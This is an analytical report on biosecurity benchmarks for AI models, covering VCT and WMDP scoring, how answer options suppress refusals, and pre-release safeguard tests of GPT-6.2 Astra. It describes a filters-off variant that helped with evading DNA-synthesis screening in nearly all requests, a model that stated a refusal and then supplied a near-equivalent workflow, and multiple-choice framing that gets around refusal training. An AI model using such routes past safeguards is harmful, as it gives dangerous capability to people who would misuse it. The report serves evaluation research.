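An expert baseline is the score of human specialists on the same questions the models answer. SecureBio asked virologists to name their areas of expertise and gave each of them questions in those areas. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, nobody received questions they had helped write or review. The virologists could use the internet and averaged 22.1%.

On the full test, o3 scored 43.8%. SecureBio also compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that virologist had answered, and o3 did better than 94% of them. This is fairer than comparing overall scores because both sides answer the same questions. It also depends less on the all-or-nothing scoring, because only who did better matters, not by how much. But each virologist answered only part of the test, and on a short set of questions a few lucky or unlucky answers can change who comes out ahead.

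Several features of the test made it hard for the virologists. The team removed questions that a web search could answer, which made internet access less useful than in ordinary work. Time was probably short as well. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that experts taking benchmarks in this format had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. A virologist might spend days on a real failed experiment. Someone paid a flat fee also has less reason to use the full half hour than someone paid for each correct answer, and SecureBio does not mention any reward for accuracy in its account of the baseline.

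The ban on consulting colleagues may be the most artificial condition. SecureBio describes doctoral students taking pictures of their cells to several colleagues, each of whom had spent years on variations of one technique. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, funded SecureBio to compare models with groups of experts working together, reasoning that this would put the models' performance in context. Evaluators need the group comparison to find out whether a model could replace a good laboratory's collective experience, but a single expert is already a generous stand-in for a lone attacker with no colleagues to ask.

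SecureBio offers another explanation for the virologists' low scores. The answer key for each question represents the consensus of a few specialists, and individual virologists were worse than expected at identifying that consensus, while models were surprisingly good at it. SecureBio suggests that models have learned something like the wisdom of the crowd from papers, online forums and patents. If so, o3's lead shows that it can predict what a small panel of virologists would agree on. Such predictions are valuable to anyone with a failed experiment, but the panel's consensus is not necessarily right. A virologist who gave an unusual solution that works would be marked wrong, and SecureBio noticed a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the key.

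This problem grows as models improve. When a model outscores every expert, either the model or the answer key could be wrong where they disagree, and fewer people are qualified to judge which. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* lists measuring models that exceed all human experts among the field's most pressing challenges.

### Twenty-seven models on eight benchmarks

In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks, including VCT, and ran each benchmark ten times. On VCT's text-only questions, the top score rose more than fourfold over that period, and o3 scored twice as high as the expert virologists. The best models achieved this without tools such as web search, whereas the virologists had internet access.

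A model can answer the same question differently each time. Averaging ten runs removes most of that variation, but it does not reduce the variation that comes from the choice of questions. SecureBio, for example, reports a VCT score of 52.0% ± 0.3% for GPT-5.5. That margin is reasonable for comparing models on these particular questions, but a new set of 322 questions written in the same way would typically move the score by almost three points.

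Justen also found that chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, did not improve scores much over simply asking the question. Extended reasoning, a feature that lets some models work through a problem at length, usually did improve them. Using a plain prompt therefore probably lowers scores only slightly, but turning off extended reasoning may lead an evaluator to underestimate the model.

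Justen's main findings do not include an effect from refusals, but how evaluators count refusals can change a ranking. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* scored refusals as zero on its long-form virology test, while SecureBio's recent VCT scores exclude refused questions.

In a forum post about the study, Justen puts different benchmarks on a common scale by measuring how much of the distance between the experts and a perfect score a model has covered:

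normalised score = (model accuracy − expert accuracy) / (1 − expert accuracy)

A model that matches the experts scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. On the full VCT, o3's 43.8% converts to 0.28. This was about twice the experts' score, but it closed only a little over a quarter of the gap between their score and a perfect one.

Models did not lead by this much on every test in the results Hendrycks and Hiscott collected in April 2025. ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench test whether a model can reason about common laboratory protocols and find faults in them.

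| Test | Model | Model's score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | o1 | about 87% | 60% |
| VCT | o3 | 43.8% | 22.1% |
| ProtocolQA | o3 | 78% | 79% |
| BioLP-bench | o4-mini | 34% | 38% |

Hendrycks and Hiscott reasonably take all four tests as evidence that models work at or near expert level. But on the two tests closest to VCT in subject, the models only matched the experts or scored slightly below them, so their twofold lead on VCT is partly due to its questions and scoring.

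Justen found that scores on WMDP's biology questions and two other benchmarks had levelled off well below 100%. This suggests that the models had learned nearly everything those tests could measure and that some answer keys contain errors. Scores on VCT still had plenty of room to rise.

### Scores since 2023

SecureBio dates the first model to beat the median virologist, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, to February 2024. That was more than a year before anyone published the comparison, and before companies released models with extended reasoning. Scores on the full test have kept rising since then:

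| Model | Released or tested | VCT score | Virologists outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 26.9% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | early 2025 | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 61% | – |

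Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outscore every virologist who had taken the test, and GPT-5.5 was the second. After that, the share of experts outscored could no longer be used to distinguish the leading models. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.50 on Justen's scale, halfway between the experts' score and a perfect score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is close to it at the top of SecureBio's chart.

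Comparisons like these need consistent methods, which developers have not always used in their own reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found versions of VCT in the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for its VCT results, but it left out the human baseline. SecureBio now runs models from a span of more than three years with identical settings and publishes their scores on a dashboard.

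The expert baseline in the same chart is 21.6%, slightly below the original 22.1%, with no explanation for the change. SecureBio may have switched from a mean to a median, since the 22.1% is an average and the accompanying report compares GPT-6.2 Astra with "median human expert baselines". Corrections to the answer key could also have changed the figure. The half-point difference doesn't matter in practice, because the best model is about 40 points ahead.

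### VCT-v2

By late 2026, SecureBio was also using an updated test, VCT-v2, which it describes as more resistant to shortcuts. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it has 279 questions, 172 of them with images. The other 107 are text-only, six more than in the original, while the number with images has fallen by 49, so SecureBio must have added or rewritten some questions as well as removing others. The text-only part is still very hard for experts, who scored 21.1% on it.

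GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, which suggests that it didn't rely heavily on shortcuts in the original VCT. If it had, its score should have dropped on VCT-v2, as happened to every model that O'Brien and colleagues tried on the repaired WMDP questions. The new questions could be easier in some other way that hides a drop, for instance because fewer of them require the model to interpret an image. But experts scored low on the text-only part, so there is no sign that SecureBio made the test much easier.

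### Expert advice as a dual-use technology

The VCT team concluded that the skill the test measures is dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial research and deliberate harm. They argue, in a passage quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*, that expert-level troubleshooting of highly dual-use methods "should itself be considered a highly dual-use technology". They want developers to keep this capability out of publicly available systems and give access to researchers at institutions with proper safety procedures, after verifying the researchers' identities. SecureBio gives a fairly narrow example of what to withhold: detailed protocols for growing the organisms that laboratories handle at the two highest containment levels.

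Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Hiscott make the much stronger claim that if language models pass on the skills needed for a biological attack, the probability of a deliberate release rises by orders of magnitude. They argue that the risk of an attack depends on how many people have those skills, whether any of them intend harm, and how severe the result would be. Only a few hundred virologists have trained in the top programmes, but hundreds of millions of people use language models.

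This argument holds only if everyone with access to a capable model in effect has a virologist's skills, and VCT provides no evidence on this because no users took part. The test measures the quality of advice on a problem that an experienced virologist has already noticed, described and narrowed down to a list of statements. A beginner may not recognise that anything has gone wrong, or may leave out the detail that matters. SecureBio accepts part of this objection but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can get a beginner far enough to become stuck, and that VCT covers the problems where people then most need experienced help.

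A real project also takes many exchanges, and one bad suggestion can spoil the work that follows. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's research, Cai calls VCT "pretty limited" because it covers only single exchanges. A model that beats the experts can also be unreliable. Although o3 outscored 94% of the virologists, it failed to give a fully correct answer to more than half of the questions, and a beginner would have had trouble telling which ones. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from mid-2025 frequently gave incorrect advice to participants in a laboratory trial.

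SecureBio itself says that VCT "does not measure hazardousness per se", because scientists use all the techniques it covers for beneficial work every day. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* introduces a review paper by Turner (2026) that is mainly about the gap between such scores and an estimate of real-world risk.

Despite these limits, a developer cannot treat a score below its threshold for concern as proof of safety. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that some companies' thresholds are now so high that a human virologist, who could certainly do serious harm, would fall below them. But matching a virologist's score does not make a model as dangerous as a virologist, who also has hands-on training, access to a laboratory and the experience to notice when an answer is wrong.

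## The same WMDP questions with and without answer options

WMDP gives a model four answer options, but someone looking for hazardous information would normally ask an open question and expect an explanation. A model might refuse to explain and still pick the right letter. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two models every WMDP question with and without the options. The models almost never refused a question with options, even if they usually refused the same question without them.

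The two models were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Both are small open-weight models with about eight billion parameters, trained by their developers to follow instructions. The study covers only model-level refusals.

### How the team compared the formats

Some questions are incomplete without the options because they ask the reader to choose from a list. Epifantsev and colleagues reworded 394 of the 1,273 biology questions, 176 of the 408 chemistry questions and 260 of the 1,987 cyber questions, or 23% of the whole set. O'Brien and colleagues had left such questions out of Verified Cloze, but Epifantsev and colleagues kept them all, so some of their open-ended questions may have several good answers. This matters little here, since they recorded only whether the model refused the open-ended version.

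For the multiple-choice version, they looked at the token the model rated most likely to come next. If it was anything other than A, B, C or D, they counted it as a refusal. Unlike Li and colleagues' original scoring, this method can detect refusals.

For the open-ended version, the team let the models write up to 256 tokens, with some randomness in word choice. Because of this randomness, a model could answer a question one time and refuse it the next, so the team asked Llama each question ten times and Qwen eight times. A program searched the replies for common refusal phrases. The team sorted the questions into those Llama never refused, refused one to five times, and refused six or more times. Qwen refused so rarely that the team only separated the questions it refused at least once from the rest.

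### Refused without options, answered with them

Llama refused in 3,713 of its 36,680 open-ended attempts, about 10%. Qwen refused in 375 of 29,344, or 1.3%. When the questions included answer options, both models refused close to zero times, even on the questions that Llama refused most of the time in open-ended form.

Accuracy was also about the same in every group. Llama chose the right letter about as often on questions it usually refused in open-ended format as on questions it never refused, and in several subject areas it did at least as well on the refused ones. The team found no statistically significant correlation between how often a model refused a question and whether it chose the right letter.

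If refusal training distorted the probabilities of the answer letters, accuracy should be lower on the questions the model is most inclined to refuse. Epifantsev and colleagues found no sign of that, but their comparison could miss a moderate effect. The refused questions may be easier, for instance because they concern famous pathogens, and that could hide some loss of accuracy. Some groups were also small. The Qwen analysis had only 67 questions with refusals, of which the model got 40 right, and chance alone typically moves a score on 67 questions by six percentage points. Testing the same model before and after its refusal training would measure the effect more directly.

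A correct multiple-choice answer is also imperfect evidence of knowledge, because many WMDP questions contain shortcuts. Some of the knowledge that Llama seems to withhold in the open-ended format may actually be skill at multiple-choice tests.

The refusal count depends on the phrase search, which is crude. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared a similar search with a language-model grader on 11,622 responses to other safety tests. Agreement between the two methods was only 0.35 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). Relying on the search would have created, reversed or overstated four of the paper's five exploratory findings. Many of those responses were long and came from multi-step systems, which makes refusals harder to spot than in Epifantsev and colleagues' short answers.

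A check by Epifantsev and colleagues gives a rough idea of the possible error in their refusal counts. Of the Llama answers they counted as refusals, 99.5% began with "I", compared with 1.7% (about 560) of the others. Even if all of those 560 were missed refusals, Llama's refusal rate would rise only from 10% to about 12%. The check would not catch refusals that begin differently, but the error would have to be very large to remove the contrast with a rate near zero.

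### When the model settles on a letter

Both models are open-weight, so the team could also examine their internals. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Qwen3-8B has 36, and only the last layer of each produces the actual next-token prediction.

To see earlier stages, Epifantsev and colleagues used the tuned lens, a method from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). It trains a small converter for each layer to translate that layer's activations into a provisional prediction, including how likely a given token is. The team tracked the correct letter in the multiple-choice format, and a token that usually opens a refusal, such as "I" for Llama, in both formats.

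In multiple-choice format, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. It rose the same way whether or not the model refused the question in open-ended format. The probability of the refusal token stayed near zero throughout. In open-ended format, the probability of the refusal token rose gradually, over layers 11 to 25 in Llama and 16 to 35 in Qwen, and rose much further for questions the model usually refused. The pattern held separately for biology, chemistry and cyber questions.

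Epifantsev and colleagues interpret this as the model committing to a letter before a refusal has time to form. The layer numbers fit this only partly. Llama's refusal starts to build at layer 11 in open-ended format, four layers before the letter starts to emerge in multiple-choice format, where the refusal never starts. Choosing a letter at layers 15 to 18 cannot explain why no refusal had begun by layer 14, so the processing of the two formats must already differ earlier. When the team varied the instructions given with the questions, it found that the required form of the answer drives the effect.

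### The direction associated with refusal

The second piece of internal evidence treats a model's activations at one layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Earlier research had found that the points for requests a model refuses tend to be displaced in a consistent direction from the points for requests it answers. Epifantsev and colleagues estimated this direction from a separate collection of prompts:

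r = average activations for refused prompts − average activations for answered prompts

They then measured how closely the activations h for each WMDP question line up with it:

similarity = (h · r) / (‖h‖ ‖r‖)

A similarity of 1 means that the two point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated. These are the values for Llama at layer 11, where the measure separates the groups best:

| Text | Similarity to the refusal direction |
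|---|---|
| Harmless text, for reference | about 0.03 |
| Usually refused WMDP questions, with options | 0.035 to 0.038 |
| The same questions, open-ended | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Plainly harmful text, for reference | about 0.34 |

The team describes the difference between formats as roughly threefold, but the reference values give a better sense of its size. On a scale from harmless text to plainly harmful text, the open-ended questions are a little over a quarter of the way along, and the same questions with options are only about 2% along. By this measure, Llama processes a hazardous multiple-choice question much like harmless text.

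Even the open-ended questions, which Llama usually refuses, are much closer to harmless text than to plainly harmful text. This may be because WMDP questions are fairly mild, since Li and colleagues removed the ones they judged sensitive. Another possible reason is that the team estimated the direction from prompts on other subjects, which it acknowledges may make the measure less precise.

Refusal may also involve more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, including unsafe requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond a model's abilities. In the model they analysed most closely, the similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. A question could therefore score low on one refusal direction and still score high on another. This is a modest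 problem for the WMDP result, because WMDP questions presumably provoke safety refusals, and the directions for those were closer to one another than to the rest.

In Qwen, the difference between formats was in the same direction but much smaller, and all the values were close to zero. Epifantsev and colleagues call this result suggestive, which seems right because it is based on the same 67 refused questions.

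### Disabling the parts that choose the letter

These measurements show that choosing a letter and refusing rarely occur together, but not that one prevents the other. To test that, the team disabled some of Llama's attention heads, the components in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They ranked the 1,024 heads by how strongly each one pushes the output towards the four letters, then disabled the top ten while the model answered multiple-choice questions that it usually refused when they were asked without options.

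Disabling the heads that promote letters lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised the probability of the refusal token from about 0.007 to 0.05. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers barely changed either probability, so the effect was specific to the letter-promoting heads.

The experiment made the correct letter less likely and raised the probability of the refusal token about sevenfold, to 0.05. The refusal token was still far less likely than the correct letter, so the model would normally have answered anyway.

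It is also unclear whether these heads suppress refusal directly or only make the answer letters more likely. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so anything that makes the letters less likely makes other tokens more likely. If a refusal was the next most likely response to these questions, weakening the letters would make the model refuse even if the heads had no direct effect on refusal. The location of the heads favours this simpler explanation, because they are in layers 24 to 31, well after the letter has become likely and long after layer 11, where the two formats already differ.

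The result did not hold for Qwen, whose choice of letter barely changed and refusal token stayed near zero. It also disappeared in one version of the multiple-choice set-up. The behavioural finding holds for both models, but the evidence about its cause comes from one small model under particular conditions, so we can't yet assume that larger models work the same way.

### Choosing a letter when no option is right

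Models also overlook things other than hazardous content when they choose from a list. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models questions on addition, general knowledge and medicine, each with two options, both wrong. A model passed if it pointed out that neither option was right or gave the correct answer anyway.

GPT-4o answered every addition problem correctly when one of the options was correct. When both options were wrong and it was given no warning of this, it chose one of them every time. Claude 3 Opus objected in 2.5% of cases. These models could add, so inability to add does not explain their wrong answers.

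Góral and colleagues suspected that training models to be helpful makes them too likely to accept faulty questions. One comparison strongly supports this, with Qwen2-Math-7B flagging such questions 99% of the time before this training and 16% afterwards. But DeepSeekMath-7B went from 92% to 12% after instruction training and then to 100% after further training on human preferences, so the effect evidently depends on how developers train the model. Some people make the same mistake. In a quiz with three faulty questions hidden in it, 14 of 50 volunteers noticed none of them.

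Newer models do better but still make the mistake. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the right answer from ten-option mathematics questions. They told the models to abstain if no option was valid and warned that a wrong choice would lose points. Among the questions each model had answered correctly in every earlier run, GPT-5 still chose a wrong option on 10.2%, Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4% and Qwen3-8B on 8.6%. In a smaller test across many subjects, Qwen3-8B did so on 32.7%. Qwen3-8B is also one of the two models in the WMDP study, so its tendency to pick a letter extends beyond hazardous subjects.

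Epifantsev and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may explain both findings, in which quickly choosing an option displaces slower processes such as refusing or checking the question. This is plausible but untested, and the two behaviours depend on noticing different things, since a model has to spot an error to object to a faulty list of options and recognise a hazardous subject to refuse a question.

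Answer options do not always prevent refusal, either. Góral and colleagues also wrote 50 scenarios in which every option was plainly wrong or unsafe, and without special guidance GPT-4o declined to choose in 88% of them. WMDP questions are much less obviously dangerous, which may partly explain why Llama and Qwen answer them so readily.

### Format shifts in other safety tests

Gringras measured how question format affects results on tests of other behaviour. He tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on 220 questions, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. The table shows the average percentage of safe or correct answers.

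| Test | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 94.3 | 99.2 |
| Truthfulness about common misconceptions | 79.3 | 85.0 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | 33.7 | 53.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4 | 76.2 |

The differences range from about 5 to 20 percentage points, and the models looked safer without answer options on all three safety tests. The format can also change which model looks best. On the test that measures agreement with the user, GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 15 points when the questions were multiple-choice and trailed it by 15 when they were open-ended.

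This fits the WMDP result but supports it only indirectly. None of these tests covered biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and a safe answer usually meant avoiding a biased or flattering reply rather than refusing. Gringras also used a program to extract the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers but a language model to judge open-ended ones, so some of the difference between formats may come from the judge.

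Scores on the harmless general-knowledge questions fell by nine points without answer options, although the models had no reason to refuse. Recalling an answer is harder than recognising it, and some questions lose information when the options are removed. If a model's score on hazardous questions falls by 15 points without options, refusal may therefore account for only part of the drop. To estimate how much, an evaluator would need to run the same comparison on harmless questions of similar difficulty.

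### A knowledge score or a safety score

The lack of refusals on multiple-choice WMDP is an advantage for an evaluator who wants to know what a model has learned. Llama would have lost up to ten points on an open-ended version by refusing, and the multiple-choice version avoids that loss without requiring a variant of the model with its safeguards removed. xAI uses WMDP as a measure of knowledge in its model card for Grok 4.6, listing it under "dual-use knowledge". Shortcuts still inflate the multiple-choice score, so the benchmark works best alongside Verified Cloze, which also gives models no way to refuse.

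Other researchers invert the WMDP score to use it as a measure of safety. *Safetywashing* (2024), which examines whether safety benchmarks measure safety, gives a model a lower score the more questions it answers correctly. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) likewise count each correct answer on the biology questions as unsafe behaviour, and use the results of 29 models to estimate what they call "latent safety ability".

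Under this inverted scoring, a model that guesses at random gets a safety score of 75%. Llama 3.1 8B gets 27.6%, based on O'Brien and colleagues' figures for the biology questions. Grok 4.5 gets about 9%, although it refused nearly all the dangerous biology queries in one of xAI's tests with its safeguards on. The models in Epifantsev and colleagues' study almost never refused a question with options, so their inverted scores would be about the same however often they refused in ordinary conversation.

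The inverted score makes sense in research on unlearning. *Safetywashing* describes a higher score as more effective suppression of harmful capabilities, and a model without the knowledge is safer in that respect. But the score doesn't show whether a model that has the knowledge would refuse to share it.

It is also not obvious that a model should refuse a multiple-choice question. A user who can list four options, one of them correct, already has most of the information and learns only which option is right. An open-ended answer can give the user new facts and explain how they fit together. It may therefore be sensible for a model to pick a letter but decline to write the explanation, even if this behavior is accidental.

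Open-ended WMDP questions are not a good test of refusal either. Li and colleagues judged them safe to publish, so a model that refuses one may be over-refusing. Llama's 10% refusal rate could mean that the model is too cautious with harmless questions or not cautious enough with worrying ones. An evaluator can't tell which, because the benchmark doesn't label questions as harmless or worrying.

Epifantsev and colleagues recommend that anyone who cites multiple-choice scores in a safety assessment also report open-ended results. They suggest a summary figure, the average difference between formats in similarity to the refusal direction, but say it is not ready for use as a standard. Computing it would also require access to a model's activations, which outside evaluators of closed models rarely have. Closed models often have filters too, which can block a multiple-choice question before the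 model answers.

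## Pre-release tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards on, off and removed

Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, it gave SecureBio versions with every safeguard on, versions with the biological filters off, and one with neither filters nor refusal training. The tests revealed a weakness in the model's refusal training that nobody could have found by testing the released model.

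### The timetable and the versions

SecureBio received access on 26 October and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release, so OpenAI had time to act on the results. Customers could not read them until SecureBio published a summary on 2 December, two weeks after the model went on sale.

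All the versions came from the same checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one point in its training. Differences between their results should therefore come from the safeguards, not from what the model had learned.

| Version | Safeguards in place | What an evaluator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Refusal training and filters | How much help reaches a customer |
| Classifiers-off | Refusal training only | Whether the model itself refuses when no filter steps in |
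| Safeguards-removed | Neither | What the model knows and can do |

SecureBio tested knowledge with five sets of questions, including VCT and its update, VCT-v2. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test applies the same approach to a few groups of viruses that an expert panel considered especially open to misuse. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers standard laboratory methods, and World-Class Biology asks open-ended questions that only a handful of specialists could answer.

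The first classifiers-off variant scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on both versions of VCT. It improved modestly on the human pathogen questions but did worse on molecular biology and World-Class Biology. SecureBio concluded that the model was highly capable but not a distinct step up from earlier ones. OpenAI's own tests had similar results. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a slight decline on the company's easier biology evaluations and a small gain on the harder ones.

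Four test versions of GPT-6.2 Astra scored between about 59% and 62% on VCT in SecureBio's chart, which leaves out every question that a version refused. The choice of version therefore made little difference to accuracy on the questions that the model answered.

### Dropping refusals from a score

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions, refuses 40 and gets 36 of the other 60 right. If refusals count as errors, it scores 36%. If the evaluator drops them, the model's refusal-corrected score is 36 out of 60, or 60%.

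Neither figure is the accuracy the model would have had if it had answered everything. It might have got all 40 refused questions wrong, for a total of 36%, or all of them right, for a total of 76%. In general, if *f* is the share of questions refused, *a* is the accuracy on answered questions and *b* is the accuracy the model would have had on the refused ones, then

overall accuracy = (1 − *f*) × *a* + *f* × *b*

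The evaluator can measure *f* and *a* but not *b*, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the range of possible overall accuracies is as wide as the refusal rate, here 40 percentage points. The refusal-corrected score is right only if *b* equals *a*. Overall accuracy would be 48% if the model would have got 30% of the refused questions right, and 68% if it would have got 80% right.

An evaluator can rarely tell which is more likely. Models refuse questions because of their subject, and a dangerous subject may be one that few papers discuss or every textbook covers. The format can narrow the range a little, because with four options per question, guessing would get about ten of the 40 right. The lowest realistic figure is therefore about 46%.

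SecureBio's April 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5 shows how much this affects real comparisons. The table gives its results for World-Class Biology. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, assuming all four published scores are refusal-corrected.

| Model | Refused | Refusal-corrected score | Refusals as errors | Possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | about 16% | 63.2% | 53% | 53–69% |
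| GPT-5.4 | about 16% | 57.2% | 48% | 48–64% |
| GPT-5.2 | about 16% | 56.2% | 47% | 47–63% |
| GPT-5.5 test version | 4.9% | 53.2% | 51% | 51–55% |

GPT-5.5 ranks last if the evaluator drops refusals and second if the evaluator counts them as errors. All four ranges overlap, so these results cannot establish which model knows the most, even with a refusal rate of only 16%.

Other sets had far more refusals. On the human pathogen questions, the GPT-5.5 test version scored 64.7% and refused almost nothing. Only GPT-5.4, which refused 35% of the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90%, had higher refusal-corrected scores. If a model refuses 90% of a test and gets 70% of the rest right, its accuracy on the whole test could be anywhere from 7% to 97%. SecureBio fades the points on its charts for models that refused more than a quarter of a test, and adds a warning sign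 above 90%. Without these markings, a reader would conclude from the scores that Opus 4 knew more than GPT-5.5 about dangerous pathogens.

The calculation also assumes that every response is either an answer or a refusal, but some responses are both. On one planning task in protein design, the GPT-5.5 test version stated a refusal in every run, but then often researched an "alternative" workflow that met many of the original task's criteria. SecureBio's refusal-corrected figures exclude any run with a refusal statement, so this task has no refusal-corrected score, even though the model supplied useful material. On several tasks, the model's raw accuracy was higher than the share of runs it had not refused. Excluding refusals can therefore hide help that a user would have received.

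### A benchmark whose leader depends on the scoring

Wang, Xu and colleagues report results under both scoring methods in *BioSecBench-Function*. Their benchmark gives AI agents 111 tasks in interpreting data from published experiments on viruses, bacteria and toxins. One task is to judge whether measurements show that a coronavirus variant escapes an antibody. The work is meant to help with outbreaks, but some of it comes from dual-use research, and several developers' filters block much of it.

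The team tested 22 combinations of a model and a harness, which is the software that gives an agent its tools and instructions. Each combination attempted every task three times. These are four of the results:

| Model and harness | Refused | Refusals dropped | Refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 17% | 50.3% (1st) | 42.3% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, PI | 31% | 44.6% (3rd) | 31% (11th) |
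| Grok 4.6, Grok Build | 0.6% | 44.1% (4th) | 44.1% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, PI | 35% | 38% (11th) | 25% (15th) |

Opus 5 leads if refusals are dropped, and Grok 4.6 leads if they count as failures. Someone choosing a tool for outbreak work may reasonably prefer the second ranking, because refused tasks don't get done. The first ranking is probably a better measure of ability. Opus 5 solved half of the runs it didn't refuse, and it would have overtaken Grok 4.6 in the second ranking by solving about 11% of those it did. But with only 111 tasks, a two-point lead could easily come from the choice of tasks.

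Wang and colleagues prefer to exclude refusals from the score, because counting them as failures would penalise a model for its safeguards and because refusing is sometimes the correct response. They still do not treat the result as a clean measure of ability, because they think refusals "confound capability rather than bias it in a correctable way".

Their figures support this. When refusals count as failures, the average pass rate falls from 64.9% to 38.1% in the easiest of the named threat categories, but only from 27.9% to 24.8% in the hardest. Grok models, which refused almost nothing, also did best in the easiest category, so those tasks do seem easier. Models with strict filters therefore lost many tasks they might well have solved, which tends to make their refusal-corrected scores too low.

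In one comparison within that category, however, refusals made the score too high. Opus 4.8 got 100% with the PI harness and 58% with Claude Code. With PI, it refused hard tasks that it attempted and failed with Claude Code, and the refused tasks were excluded from the score. With refusals counted as failures, the two results are 38% and 36%. Since refusals can make a score either too high or too low, no single adjustment could correct for both effects.

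Almost all the refusals came from system-level filters, which accounted for every refusal by Anthropic's models, 99.4% of those by OpenAI's and 97.4% of those by Google's. xAI's models refused in only nine of 1,332 runs, and all nine refusals came from the model itself. A filter can end an exchange before the model has had a chance to refuse, so these figures do not show that the other companies' models would have helped without the filters.

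### The refusals missing behind the filters

SecureBio found such a case in GPT-6.2 Astra. One of SecureBio's practical tasks involves evading the safety screening of synthetic DNA orders, which a well-protected model should refuse to help with. Earlier OpenAI test versions had refused every request on this task when their filters were off.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
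| Production safeguards, all three configurations | 100% |
| First classifiers-off variant | 2.1% |
| Updated classifiers-off variant | 100% |
| Safeguards-removed variant | 0% |

System-level blocks made the production versions refuse everything throughout the assessment. An evaluator with access only to those versions would have seen complete refusal both before and after OpenAI changed the model. The safeguards-removed variant scored 69.8% on the task, slightly below the 72.8% of the equivalent GPT-6 Astra variant, so the model was able to help, and with the filters off almost nothing stopped it from trying.

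SecureBio reported the problem in its preliminary findings, and OpenAI then supplied the variant that refused 100% of requests. SecureBio considers refusal training important as a second layer because people may find ways past a filter and developers sometimes switch filters off for trusted customers. Refusal training adds less protection if it fails on the same requests as the filter, and almost none if the model hardly ever refuses.

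In the 97.9% of cases where it did not refuse, the model sometimes replaced the dangerous material in the request with something harmless and helped with that instead. SecureBio says this can reduce the direct risk, but the advice might still work for the dangerous version. Counting refusals puts this behaviour in nearly the same category as full cooperation, although the two are not equally serious.

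It is unclear why the refusals had disappeared. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reported adjusting the refusal boundaries of its GPT-6.2 models for high-risk requests after it saw them become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. This may be the same correction, but the two accounts are not enough to confirm it.

The 100% result for the updated variant is also limited evidence that the problem was fixed, because OpenAI knew which task had exposed it and SecureBio used the same task to check the repair. SecureBio's rules forbid developers to train on its tests, but OpenAI could have trained the model on similar requests and fixed its responses to only a narrow range of them. A new set of high-risk tasks would be a better check. The jump from 2.1% to 100% might also bring more refusals of harmless questions. This task cannot detect those refusals,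 but tests such as BioTIER are designed to measure them.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic separate ability from safeguards

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which reports the company's own tests, covers capabilities and safeguards separately. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI rated the model "High", the level at which the company requires stronger safeguards, so the rating does not depend on the filters working.

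*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes a description of a test in which OpenAI invited two experts in pandemic science to use a safeguards-removed variant and try to obtain sensitive, unpublished information about biological threats. They reported that the model struggled to combine known biological concepts into new threats. The test would have made little sense with the safeguards on, because the public version's failure to produce such ideas could have been a refusal. The finding is only the judgement of two people, who deliberately used short, open-ended prompts, and OpenAI has withheld the details as too sensitive.

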